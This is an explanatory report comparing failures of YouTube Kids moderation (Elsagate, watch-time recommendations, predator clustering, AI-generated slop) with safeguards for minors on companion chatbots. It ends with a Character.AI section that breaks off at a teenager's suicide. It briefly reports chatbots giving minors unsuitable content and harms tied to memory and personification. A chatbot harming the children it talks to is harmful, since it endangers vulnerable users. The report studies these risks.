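# What the failures of children's video moderation teach about safeguards for minors on AI companion chatbots

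## How video platforms and companion chatbots decide what a child sees

YouTube Kids is a free video app for children that YouTube released in February 2015. Software selects most of its videos from the main YouTube site. Disturbing videos made to look like children's cartoons have repeatedly got through.

A companion chatbot is an AI system that talks in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. Replika sells a chatbot for this purpose, as did Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. ChatGPT and other general assistants also count when people use them this way. Both video platforms and chatbots reach large numbers of minors (anyone under 18). US law draws an important line at 13, so "children" here means those under 13 and "teenagers" means those from 13 to 17.

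Video platforms and chatbot companies face the same three problems. They have to identify which users are minors (age), tell harmful videos or replies from harmless ones (classification), and make money without earning more when minors are harmed (incentives). YouTube has worked on these problems for about a decade longer than the chatbot companies, and outsiders have measured how well several of its fixes worked. How much that record helps with chatbots depends partly on how each service works.

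### From an upload to a child's screen

When someone uploads a cartoon to YouTube, they include a title, a thumbnail image and a declaration of whether the video is made for children. YouTube's software compares the file with databases of copyrighted and known illegal material, then runs classifiers, which are programs that sort videos into categories such as "suitable" and "disturbing". Most videos go public before any employee has watched them. Employees could hardly watch everything first, since by 2017 people were uploading about 400 hours of video every minute. Human reviewers usually look at a video only after a classifier or a viewer has flagged it. YouTube Kids filters public videos again to choose which may appear in the app, and since 2018 parents have been able to restrict the app to channels that people have reviewed.

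Software called a recommender system then chooses which videos to show, usually by predicting what a viewer will watch. Retrieval cuts an enormous catalogue down to a short list of candidates, and ranking puts the list in order. *PLUM* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube engineers now use language models for retrieval. They give each video a "Semantic ID", a short string of tokens that represents its content, and train a language model to take data about the viewer and write out the IDs of videos to recommend. A later paper on YouTube's system, *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), also covers ranking, for which the engineers used the IDs of the candidate video, the video now playing and the videos in the viewer's watch history as inputs.

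The engineers judged the change by what they call "satisfied engagement" (engagement generally means how long and how often people use a service). It rose by 0.80% on the page where people watch videos and by 0.09% across the whole site, gains the engineers regard as substantial shifts in daily behaviour at YouTube's scale. None of the three inputs measures whether a video suits a four-year-old. Two cartoons with the same characters and colours could plausibly get similar IDs even if one turns violent halfway through, so suitability needs a separate check. If the family shares a tablet, the watch history may also belong to a parent or an older brother.

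When a cartoon ends, autoplay starts the next recommended video unless it is off. YouTube turned autoplay off by default for minors' accounts in 2021, but a child watching on a parent's account gets the parent's setting.

### From a message to a reply

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that nobody at school would notice if she disappeared. The app adds her message to the end of a much longer text and sends it all to the model. That text starts with the company's standing instructions and, on a service with characters, a description of the character, often written by another user. Then come stored memories from earlier conversations (her name, her dog, the argument she had last week) and the recent exchange.

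The model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to produce replies that raters scored highly. It generates its reply one token, or piece of a word, at a time, picking each at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same message can get different replies. If the company runs a filter, a classifier checks the girl's message, the draft reply or both, and can block the reply, replace it with the number of a crisis line, or hand the conversation to a more cautious model. The app then displays the result and may save new information to memory, which changes the text it assembles next time.

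Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) traces many of the harms that lawsuits and researchers have documented to memory and personification. The group campaigns for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies, so it is not neutral. Its point is still awkward for the industry, because memory and a personality are most of what makes a chatbot a companion. A company can weaken these features for minors, but without them the product would no longer be a companion chatbot.

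Nearly every safeguard depends on when the content is made and how many people receive it. A cartoon on YouTube exists before any child sees it, and every viewer gets the same file. YouTube can therefore check it in advance, and removing it protects everyone who would have watched it later. A companion chatbot's reply does not exist until the child has written her message, and probably nobody else will ever get it. The company can test its model on sample conversations and filter each reply just before it appears, but it cannot review the reply itself ahead of time. Whether a reply is harmful also depends on context. For example, "you don't need them" is harmless advice about a pair of shoes but terrible advice about a child's parents.

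A chatbot company is better placed than YouTube in one respect, because it controls the model that generates the content. It can change millions of conversations at once by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, whereas YouTube can only pay, warn or ban the people who upload videos.

### What an extra minute is worth

YouTube earns most of its money from advertising and shares part of that revenue with uploaders. It also sells ad-free subscriptions. The more people watch, the more ads it can show. To use made-up but plausible figures, if advertisers pay $10 per thousand showings and a viewer sees one ad every six minutes, an extra hour of viewing brings in ten cents, and sending the video costs far less than that. The uploaders' share pays outsiders to make whatever gets watched, including by toddlers who cannot yet tell an official Peppa Pig episode from an imitation.

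Companion chatbots mostly rely on subscriptions, often around $10 a month, and some sell extras inside the app, such as clothes for the companion's avatar. Some carry advertisements and, like video platforms, earn more from them the longer people stay. Under a flat subscription, heavier use lowers profit, because every reply uses computing power and the fee stays the same. Free users who see no advertisements add costs but bring in no revenue. If a reply costs a twentieth of a cent and a subscriber gets 200 a day, that subscriber costs the company $3 a month but pays the same fee as one who hardly talks.

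Subscribers who rarely use a chatbot cost the company less to serve, but they also tend to cancel. Free users who grow attached to the chatbot are the most likely to subscribe, and attached subscribers renew. A young company may also need high usage figures to show investors. Chatbot companies therefore have an incentive to keep teenagers talking, but it depends on attachment, while YouTube's depends on minutes watched. A cap on daily use would directly cut YouTube's advertising income, whereas it might save a subscription chatbot money in the short run and lose it customers later.

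### The US law behind both

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, requires the services it covers to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Since 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has counted identifiers that track a browser or device across the internet as personal information. Personalised advertising depends on these identifiers. Because COPPA governs only data, it does not stop a company from showing a child a frightening video. It also does not cover teenagers.

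The law covers services directed to children, and general-audience services that have "actual knowledge" that a particular user is a child. A company does not have actual knowledge merely because it should have guessed. A general-audience service that never asks about age, or that accepts a false birth year, can therefore have many children among its users and few duties towards them. Companies also have a reason not to find out users' ages, because knowing that a user is a child would bring more duties.

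Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. If an uploader's video harms a child, parents who sue YouTube as the video's publisher will usually lose. Courts disagree about whether the law also protects a platform's own recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that it did not protect TikTok's, but other courts have ruled that recommendations are covered.

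Section 230 fits chatbots badly because no outside person wrote the reply. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who drafted the law, said in 2023 that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Some services let users write the characters, which complicates this a little, but the company's model still composes the sentences. A chatbot company may therefore be more exposed to lawsuits than YouTube ever was. However, no federal law specifically requires it to test for harm to minors or guard against it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, though California and New York have their own chatbot laws.

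### Finding minors, and finding harm

Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age. Age verification checks a document or record, such as a passport. Age estimation uses a face or a similar signal. Age inference is a guess based on behaviour on the service, such as what someone watches or writes about. Asking users to type in a birth date is none of the three, because nobody checks the answer.

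All these methods make mistakes, and so do the classifiers that look for harmful material. A false positive is a harmless item, or an adult, that the system wrongly flags. A false negative is a harmful item, or a minor, that it wrongly lets through. How much trouble the errors cause depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all items or users that really belong to the category. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of harmful items that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged items that are truly harmful is

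*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose 1% of a million videos are disturbing, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 9,500 disturbing videos and 49,500 harmless ones, so only 16% of the videos it flags are disturbing, and it still misses 500. If one video in a thousand is disturbing, that share falls below 2%. If a classifier for detecting minors had the same error rates, a much larger share of its flags would be correct, because minors are less rare. On a service where a tenth of users are minors, about two thirds of the people flagged would be minors, and the rest would be adults whom the company had treated as teenagers.

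Wrongly blocking something can also do more harm on a chatbot than on a video platform. If YouTube Kids removes a harmless cartoon, the child can watch another, but a teenager whom a chatbot's filter wrongly cuts off while describing a bad week may have nothing else to turn to.

### How many minors use these services, and for what

Video reaches children before chatbots do. In a May 2025 survey of 3,054 US parents, reported in Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, 85% of parents with a child aged 12 or under said the child watched YouTube, as did 62% of parents with a child under two.

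The most detailed recent figures on children's AI use come from *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's media. The group commissioned a March 2026 survey of 1,204 US minors aged 9 to 17. Overall, 86% used AI in some form, but that includes AI summaries at the top of search results, so the figure is a poor measure of how many use AI for companionship. The last row below is calculated from the survey's figures.

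| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use any AI | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Have used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, among AI users | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| The same, among everyone of that age | 23% | 35% | 44% |

Discussing feelings or problems with AI once is very different from having an AI companion. Only 5% of AI users did so daily. Only 5% of all respondents would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person, compared with 14% of those who often felt lonely.

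Other surveys give much higher numbers, largely because they measure something else. When Michael Robb presented the survey behind Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), he described a definition of companions that excluded homework helpers but included chatting about one's day and role-play with fictional characters, which a teenager can do on almost any chatbot. A Pew survey reported in The Star's *Survey* (2025) found that 64% of US teenagers had used a chatbot of any kind, and that far fewer used Character.AI than ChatGPT. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, nearly two thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when in distress. That figure does not distinguish a student who asks ChatGPT to calm her down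 before a chemistry test from one who has an AI boyfriend.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gallup reported companionship separately from other uses of AI. While 82% had looked something up with AI and 68% had asked it for advice, 33% had used it as a companion. Many respondents were adults, so the 33% is not a figure for minors. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether the loneliness came first.

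The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The figures come from a separate survey of 1,211 minors by the institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media. Better checks at sign-up would catch only some of these children. ChatGPT works without an account, and in the March survey 47% of AI users aged 9 to 12 used AI on a school device and 37% on a shared family device.

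Chatbot companies cannot rely on minors to report problems the way YouTube relies on viewers' complaints. Common Sense Media found that 17% of minors who used chatbots had seen or been told something by one that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of that group had told a trusted adult about it.

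## Disturbing videos on YouTube Kids since 2015

YouTube launched its children's app in the United States on 23 February 2015 and told parents they could "rest a little easier" because it had narrowed the selection to videos suitable for children (YouTube, 2015). Apple's store listed the app for "Ages 5 and Under". The app had large pictures, a timer, voice search for children who could not yet spell, and a setting to turn search off.

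Shimrit Ben-Yair, who managed YouTube Kids, told the news site TechCrunch that software first filtered YouTube's catalogue for child-friendliness and that a team then checked a sample by hand. Checking a sample shows roughly how often the software makes mistakes, but it leaves most of them in the app.

### The complaint of May 2015

Campaigners found many of those mistakes within three months. Nine US groups had already complained to the FTC in April about advertising in the app. On 19 May two of them, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Campaign for Commercial Free Childhood, followed up with *Request for Investigation into Google’s Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2015). They had found sexual language over cartoon animation, a parody of the gangster film *Casino* in which Bert and Ernie from Sesame Street swear, jokes about drugs and paedophilia, and at least 13 Budweiser commercials.

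The campaigners found most of these videos by searching, often for innocent words. Searching for "dog ad" brought up a beer commercial, "matches" brought up an eight-minute video of someone lighting matches, and "why choose" brought up a talk about suicide. Most of the videos were ordinary adult material, not disguised as children's content, that the filter had missed. Because the campaigners were looking for bad videos, their list cannot show how often a child would have come across one. They also noticed that searches influenced the app's recommendations, and after a while the app for under-fives was suggesting videos about wine tasting.

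The parents' reviews attached to the letter describe disturbing content instead. One parent wrote that a four-year-old who was too young to search had watched play-dough and baking videos until the app began to suggest videos of toys stabbing each other. The child then opened what looked like a game about Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, which asked her to cut Elsa open and deliver a baby. The fake cartoons that caused a scandal in 2017 were therefore already in the app, and in the FTC's files, two and a half years earlier.

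The FTC said it was reviewing the complaints, according to The Next Web. In a June 2015 letter, Senator Bill Nelson asked Google how it selected the videos (reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nelson Seeks Answers from Google on YouTube Kids App Content*, 2015). That October, YouTube announced that it would ask parents during setup whether to turn search on or off. In November 2016 it let parents block individual videos and channels, though they could block a video only after someone in the family had come across it.

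### How the videos reached children

By November 2017 YouTube Kids had more than 11 million weekly viewers in 37 countries. On 4 November the New York Times reported that disturbing videos were getting past the app's filters, and two days later the artist and writer James Bridle published a long essay on the same subject, *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* (Bridle, 2017). Internet users had already named the phenomenon "Elsagate". Bridle's essay is mostly about the main YouTube site, but the app drew its videos from there.

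A typical video used characters children already trusted, such as Peppa Pig, Elsa or Spider-Man, without permission. Parents could rely on the brand on television, where one company made every episode, but anyone could upload a Peppa Pig video to YouTube. When Bridle searched for Peppa Pig there, all but one of the results on the first page came from the official channel, and the exception was easy to overlook.

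The uploader then filled the title with popular search terms. One title Bridle found began "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors Finger Family". No person would say this, but it matches many searches and helps the software treat the video as similar to thousands of others. The thumbnail often showed nothing worrying. Canada's CTV News reported in March 2017 that some videos with child-friendly thumbnails contained monsters, blood and chases.

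Next, the video had to get into the app. In a statement to the games site Polygon, preserved by the AI Incident Database, YouTube said it used machine learning, algorithms and user reports to decide what the app contained. A video with Peppa Pig in the picture and "nursery rhymes" in the title looks like a children's video on most of the signals that software can easily check. Makers of fake cartoons could also learn by trial and error which uploads got through.

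After that, autoplay started each new video without the child choosing it. GBH (2017), the Boston public broadcaster, retold a case from the Times report in which a mother found her three-year-old son watching *PAW Patrol* characters pretend to kill themselves. Many such videos carried advertisements, which earned money for both the uploaders and Google.

Many parents seem to have assumed that people had checked the videos. "Who is filtering these videos?" one 2015 reviewer asked. Quartz's *2017 woke parents to the wonders and horrors of streaming video* points out that YouTube did warn parents at signup that it did not check every video by hand and that a child might find something unsuitable. But parents also saw the app's name, its cheerful design and a store listing that described it as full of age-appropriate videos, which could outweigh a warning on a setup screen.

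### Watch time

The main site's recommender also favoured videos that kept small children watching. In 2012 YouTube changed the recommender's target from clicks to watch time, the minutes people spend on a video. Targeting clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, since a viewer who left after five seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end.

Three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described the method in 2016. The ranking model learns from past occasions on which the site offered somebody a video. An offer that the viewer ignored counts once. An offer that the viewer accepted counts in proportion to the time spent watching. If the site offered a certain kind of video *N* times, *k* people clicked, and person *i* watched for *T*ᵢ seconds, the model learns the odds

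Σ*T*ᵢ / (*N* − *k*).

When few people click, this score is close to the average viewing time per offer. Suppose the site offers a short cartoon 1,000 times, and 100 people click and watch for 30 seconds each. The score is 3,000/900, or about 3.3. An hour-long nursery rhyme compilation that gets only 20 clicks from 1,000 offers, but plays for ten minutes each time, scores 12,000/980, or about 12.2, and ranks higher.

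Watch time is a tolerable measure of whether adults like a video, but a toddler strapped into a pushchair may keep watching whatever is on the screen until a parent comes back. Bridle noticed that many children's channels had joined short clips into compilations of an hour or more, as one would expect if uploaders were rewarded for watch time. In 2026 a California jury found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026).

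### Fakes, jokes and bulk production

Some makers deliberately disguised their videos. The Times traced a channel of counterfeit cartoons called Super Zeus TV to a website registered in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said about 100 people were working on the videos. A sister channel, Super Ares TV, was presented as made for children's learning and development. When the newspaper asked about it, whoever ran the account replied that the video was a funny story and advised the reporter to "take it easy", according to Dailymotion's *On YouTube Kids, Startling Videos Slip Past Filters*, which reposts part of the article. The motive looks commercial, and the makers probably did not care whether the videos frightened children as long as children watched them.

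Other videos were jokes for teenagers and adults, such as the many Peppa Pig parodies in which she drinks bleach or eats her father. Adults can tell these are jokes because they clash with the original, but a three-year-old just sees Peppa drinking bleach. The parodists may not want to reach children at all, but when Bridle searched for "peppa pig dentist", the first page of results included a video in which the dentist tortures Peppa instead of reassuring her, as in the official episode.

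Many more videos were mass-produced. Bridle counted at least 17 million versions of one nursery song, "Finger Family". BABYFUN TV, the channel behind the "Wrong Heads" video, had only 170 subscribers, but thousands of channels like it recombined the same songs, characters and crying babies. Most of their videos were odd rather than frightening. Bridle could not tell how much of this was made by people and how much by software, and warned that bots accounted for many of the views.

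The distinction matters because each remedy works on only some makers. Withdrawing advertising hurts a company that makes videos for money but not a teenager who uploads parodies for fun. Asking makers to label adult humour works on honest parodists but not on people who disguise their videos on purpose. The videos are also hard to sort by intention. The dentist video began as a cruel parody and ended with Peppa as a set of dancing robots teaching the colours, and Bridle did not know which group it belonged to.

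Unlike the videos described above, Toy Freaks showed real children. Greg Chism, a single father, filmed his two daughters in gross-out scenes, sometimes crying, vomiting or in pain. The channel had more than 8.5 million subscribers and was among the 100 most viewed on YouTube. YouTube closed it in November 2017 under a child endangerment rule it had just widened. Police in Illinois and Missouri looked into the case but brought no charges. Chism later told the journalist Jon Ronson, for a book published in 2026, that YouTube had enrolled him in an online course, given him a personal adviser and encouraged the kind of titles and content that drew viewers. Chism has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but it would not be surprising if a company that sells advertising coached one of its most-watched channels.

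### How rare were they?

YouTube told the Times that such videos were "the extreme needle in the haystack". It gave a figure of 0.005%, which journalists reported in three different ways. One press report in the AI Incident Database describes it as the share of videos in the app that the filters missed and users then flagged over 30 days. Quartz describes it as the share that YouTube removed, and Polygon as the share of all content in the app that was disturbing and against the rules.

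The first two are counts of what YouTube heard about. The third would measure everything in the app, which would have required YouTube to check a random sample. If the first version is right, the figure depends on how often viewers complain, and most of these viewers were too young to complain.

Even if the 0.005% figure is accurate, many children could still have seen disturbing videos. The figure equals one video in 20,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the same share held for views and that each of the app's 11 million weekly viewers watched 20 videos a week. A single child would see a disturbing video about once in 19 years, but about 11,000 children would see one every week. The videos could therefore be rare, as YouTube said, and still keep reaching children, as parents complained on Facebook.

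### What YouTube did in 2017 and 2018

YouTube's first measure, announced in June 2017, was to withdraw advertising from videos that showed children's characters behaving violently or offensively. Wright's *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* reports that by 22 November it had done so for 3 million videos and then, after tightening the rule, for another 500,000. The scandal broke anyway, and videos without advertisements stay on the site, where the recommender can go on suggesting them.

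Johanna Wright, a YouTube vice president, then reported that the company had closed over 50 channels in a week and deleted thousands of videos. Tubefilter's *YouTube Details Its Efforts To Remove More Than 150,000 Inappropriate Children’s Videos* (2017) notes that those videos had together already collected billions of views. Five days later, YouTube told BuzzFeed News that it had closed more than 270 accounts and removed over 150,000 videos. It had also turned off comments on more than 625,000 videos that child predators had targeted.

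In December the chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced more staff. Journalists often describe this as the hiring of 10,000 moderators. Wojcicki, in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, in fact set a target for 2018 of over 10,000 people in total, across all of Google, working on every kind of content that might break the rules. The post did not say how many would look at children's videos. (It also mentions 150,000 removed videos, but those were extremist ones.)

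New videos took about five days to pass from YouTube's main site to the children's app, and YouTube also tried to use this delay to catch bad ones. Sophos, a security company, reports that YouTube hoped users would flag these videos in that time, so that they would get an age limit on the main site and stay out of the app. This protection for children in the app depended on the first viewers on the main site, who were often children themselves.

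YouTube's moderation of its Kids app did not work especially well. In February 2018 the BBC's children's news programme *Newsround* searched the app and found a video on how to sharpen knives and another of *PAW Patrol* characters on a burning plane. YouTube said it was "very sorry", according to Slashdot's *YouTube Kids App Still Showing Disturbing Videos*. In March Business Insider found conspiracy-theory videos in the app. According to Fortune (2018), YouTube removed the ones the reporters had pointed out, but many similar ones stayed up. YouTube replied that the videos had averaged only about 100 views each in the app.

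The most important fix came on 25 April 2018, when *Introducing new choices for parents to further customize YouTube Kids* (Beser, 2018) announced that turning search off would now limit a child to channels that YouTube's team had verified. Previously, a child with search turned off could still get recommendations from the app's wider, software-filtered catalogue. Parents could also pick collections from partners such as Sesame Workshop and, later that year, approve each video and channel themselves.

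| Measure | Scale | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Software filter for the app, 2015 | Every video in the app | Before a child sees the video there |
| Flagging by users, 2015, and blocking by parents, 2016 | 0.005% of videos in 30 days, on one reading | After somebody has seen it |
| Withdrawing advertising, June 2017 | 3.5 million videos by late November | After upload, and the video stays up |
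| Closing channels and deleting videos, November 2017 | Over 270 accounts and 150,000 videos | After the first viewers, before later ones |
| Age limits on flagged videos, November 2017 | No figure | After viewing on the main site, ideally before the app |
| More reviewers, 2018 | Target of over 10,000 people across Google | Mostly after a classifier or user flags something |
| Verified channels only, April 2018 | Families who turn search off | Before a child sees anything from the channel |

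Only the curated modes limited children to material a person had approved, and YouTube's staff approved channels rather than each new video. These modes also offered much less to watch, and parents had to switch them on. YouTube kept the software-filtered version for families who wanted a wider choice, and James Beser, who ran the product, repeated that no system was perfect. The main YouTube site, where many children were watching on a parent's account, had no such modes.

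### Harmless videos, harmful recommendations

The next scandal involved videos that a careful reviewer would have approved. Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch, researchers working with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, were studying YouTube in Brazil. Their program opened a video, followed the site's top recommendations, and repeated this thousands of times to map which videos the system connected. The recommendations led from sexual videos of adults to videos that stressed how young the women were, and eventually to ordinary home videos of children, some in swimsuits.

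The New York Times published the finding in June 2019. A mother near Rio de Janeiro told the newspaper that her ten-year-old daughter had uploaded a video of herself and a friend playing in a pool. The video had 400,000 views within days.

Nobody at YouTube had designed this. The recommender grouped videos largely by who watched them, so it needed no information about anyone's desires. Some adults with a sexual interest in children had watched one home video after another, and the recommender grouped those videos and offered them to people with similar viewing histories. A better classifier for disturbing videos would not have helped, because the videos themselves were not disturbing.

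In February 2019 a video by the YouTuber Matt Watson showed that predators were using the comments under children's videos to point each other to particular moments. Disney, Nestlé and other advertisers suspended their spending, and YouTube switched off comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors. In June the researchers asked YouTube to go further and stop recommending any videos of children, which it could already detect automatically.

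The company refused, telling the Times that recommendations were the biggest source of traffic and that turning them off would hurt uploaders who depended on the clicks. It did limit recommendations of videos that it judged to put minors at risk, and said it had applied the change to tens of millions of videos. The company's objection has some merit, since a blanket rule would have cut off family channels and child musicians along with the pool videos. But a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations produced more than 70% of viewing time, and YouTube first gave up comments, which brought in far less.

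That September it also settled a privacy case with the FTC, which changed how it treats videos made for children.

### Boys' accounts and gun videos

In May 2023 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group critical of large technology companies, published a test of what YouTube recommends to boys who like video games. The group set up four accounts, two as nine-year-olds and two as 14-year-olds, and played gaming videos on each. It then clicked on the recommended videos with one account in each pair and ignored them with the other. It logged the recommendations for about a month.

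The nine-year-old's account that clicked received 382 videos about real firearms, about 12 a day, compared with 34 for the one that did not click. The accounts set up as those of 14-year-olds also received gun videos. Recommendations in the test included depictions of school shootings and instructions for making a handgun fully automatic. The group argued that many of the videos broke YouTube's rules.

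YouTube's spokesperson replied that the company offered safer options for younger viewers, that users under 17 needed a parent's permission, and that it linked the accounts of children under 13 to a parent's account. These measures all concern how a family sets up the service and do not explain why an account with a stated age of nine got the videos.

The study used only four accounts, so the elevenfold difference shows what can happen but doesn't estimate what happens to nine-year-olds in general. An account that clicks on whatever YouTube suggests also behaves differently from most boys, who get bored, switch topics or stop watching. But the design does address platforms' frequent objection that users only get what they ask for. Both accounts started with gaming videos, and the difference between them was whether they accepted YouTube's suggestions.

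### Did the repairs last?

The crudest Elsagate videos became harder to find. In March 2021, Wired found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*, but they were on the main site, not in YouTube Kids, and often only the thumbnail was shocking. Wired did not consider this a repeat of 2017. In 2022, Newsweek found videos that used game characters popular with children and contained drugs, murders and school shootings. YouTube again said the videos were not in YouTube Kids.

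That answer matters less than it seems, because so many children use the main site. *Young Kids and YouTube*, a study by Common Sense Media and the University of Michigan, examined videos that children aged eight and under had actually watched, rather than bad examples researchers had searched for. It rated 27% of the videos unsuitable for the child's age, according to Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads*. Physical violence was the most common kind of negative content. "Unsuitable" covers much that nobody would call disturbing, and other researchers have used classifiers to measure disturbing videos separately.

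Generative AI then made bulk production almost free. In 2017, the Vietnamese company had about 100 people working on its cartoons. In early 2026, the New York Times interviewed Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Sargodha, Pakistan, who had taught herself to make AI videos for children and now did it full-time. One channel, Jo Jo Funland, posted more than 10,000 videos in the seven months after August 2025, according to LA School Report, while Sesame Street had posted about 3,900 in 20 years.

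Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* describes how the Times tested the recommendations. Over several weeks, reporters opened a private browser, played a video from a popular children's channel such as CoComelon or Ms. Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos by hand and used an AI detector as a further check. In one session, starting with CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images. A horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg, and animals did gymnastics on tightropes beside letters of the alphabet.

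People have since quoted the 40% figure more broadly than the test allows. In April 2026, the children's advocacy group Fairplay organised a letter to Google and YouTube, signed by more than 230 organisations and experts. According to Digital Watch's *Experts warn YouTube AI slop harms children and demand action*, the letter gives 40% as the share of AI content after shows like CoComelon. The Times reported that figure for a single 15-minute session and gave no average. The letter's other main number, 21% of recommended Shorts, matches a November 2025 study by the video-editing company Kapwing, which looked at what YouTube shows a new user, not specifically a child.

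The reporters sent YouTube five channels as examples, and YouTube barred all five from earning advertising revenue and from appearing in YouTube Kids. They also sent three realistic AI videos from YouTube Kids, which YouTube removed from the app. YouTube deleted a video in which animals changed colour after an injection, but similar ones stayed up on the same channel. Business Insider had received a similar response in 2018. YouTube acts quickly on videos that journalists report, but others of the same kind stay up until someone reports them too.

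YouTube's rules have changed less than the technology. Uploaders must disclose AI content that a viewer could mistake for a real person, place or event. At the time of the Times test, the rule did not cover animation, so a cartoon horse with six limbs needed no label. The reporters also found that uploaders of realistic videos often ignored the rule. According to the Chinese newspaper report *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), YouTube still had no setting in May 2026 that let parents block AI-generated children's videos. In its letter, Fairplay asked YouTube to label all AI content and ban it from YouTube Kids.

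The company has chosen to target low quality instead. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, named fighting "AI slop", or low-quality AI content, as a priority for 2026 while promising to support good AI videos, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling 'AI Slop' Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June YouTube had closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to identify slop. Nothing indicates that these were children's channels, and two-year-olds cannot fill in surveys. People who make videos without showing their faces complained that the crackdown was hurting them too, which is the false-positive problem again. In August YouTube still allowed AI-generated videos that followed a set of rules, but refused to pay some of their creators, according to *YouTube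 explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026).

The curated modes of 2018 have probably held up best. A child limited to verified channels won't see Jo Jo Funland's videos unless a person at YouTube has approved the channel. Filters that screen individual videos have to keep up with every new way of making them, and one person with a laptop can now make 50 a day.

### What is known about harm

There is good evidence that children saw these videos, but much less about how the videos affected them. Most of the evidence about effects comes from parents. One wrote in a 2015 review that the children were on their third night of nightmares after a single clip based on the horror game *Five Nights at Freddy's*. There is no reason to doubt this account, and many parents reported similar reactions. But parents whose children weren't upset had no cause to write a review, so the accounts cannot show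 how common bad reactions were or how long they lasted.

Older research on film and television makes lasting fright plausible. In 1999 the psychologists Kristen Harrison and Joanne Cantor asked about 150 US students whether something on a screen had ever given them a fright that lasted after they stopped watching. About 90% remembered such an experience, and about a quarter said they still felt some of the effects. These were adults' memories, often of whole films. A two-minute Peppa Pig parody may have a weaker effect, or a stronger one on a two-year-old who thinks she is watching the real Peppa. Researchers could not ethically test this by showing such videos to randomly chosen toddlers, and nobody appears to have followed the children who saw them in 2017.

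AI videos raise a different worry, because most are nonsensical, not frightening. Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician at the University of Michigan, told the Times that they merely capture attention and at worst overload a young child. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, argued that a video of a giraffe diving into a swimming pool teaches a child nothing about giraffes or swimming, because the child has to make sense of two real things combined in a way that never happens. Both draw on research into how small children learn from screens, but few studies have yet looked at how short videos affect them.

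In August 2026 several outlets went further, reporting that violent AI slop was causing cognitive decline and violent tendencies in children. Their source was *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026), an essay about AI-generated videos of violence against fruit and vegetables. The essay drew on its authors' monitoring of TikTok and involved no experiment or clinical assessment of any child, as The Next Web pointed out that week in *An analysis links violent AI ‘slop’ to ‘brain rot’*.

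## Character.AI from its opening to teenagers to its bankruptcy

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. Americans could join at 13. By early 2024 the company reported 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service, according to Sacra, an investment research company.

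Users create most of the characters. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) describes a platform where people create characters with distinct personalities and publish them for others to talk to. To create a strict piano teacher, for example, a user gives the character a name, a picture, an opening line and a description of how she behaves. Other users can then search for the character, and the app may recommend her.

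### Characters and uploads

A published character is much like a YouTube upload, because Character.AI can check it in advance or delete it for everyone at once. Users also used famous names without permission, as the makers of fake *Frozen* videos had, and in 2025 Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter about it.

But a teenager reads much more than the description. The piano teacher's author writes perhaps a page, and the company's model writes every reply. If a 14-year-old flirts with the teacher, the model and its filters largely determine whether the teacher changes the subject. Approving a character is therefore a bit like approving a YouTube channel without seeing its future videos, except that a character's replies also differ from child to child.

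### Sewell Setzer III and the families' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He grew attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024.

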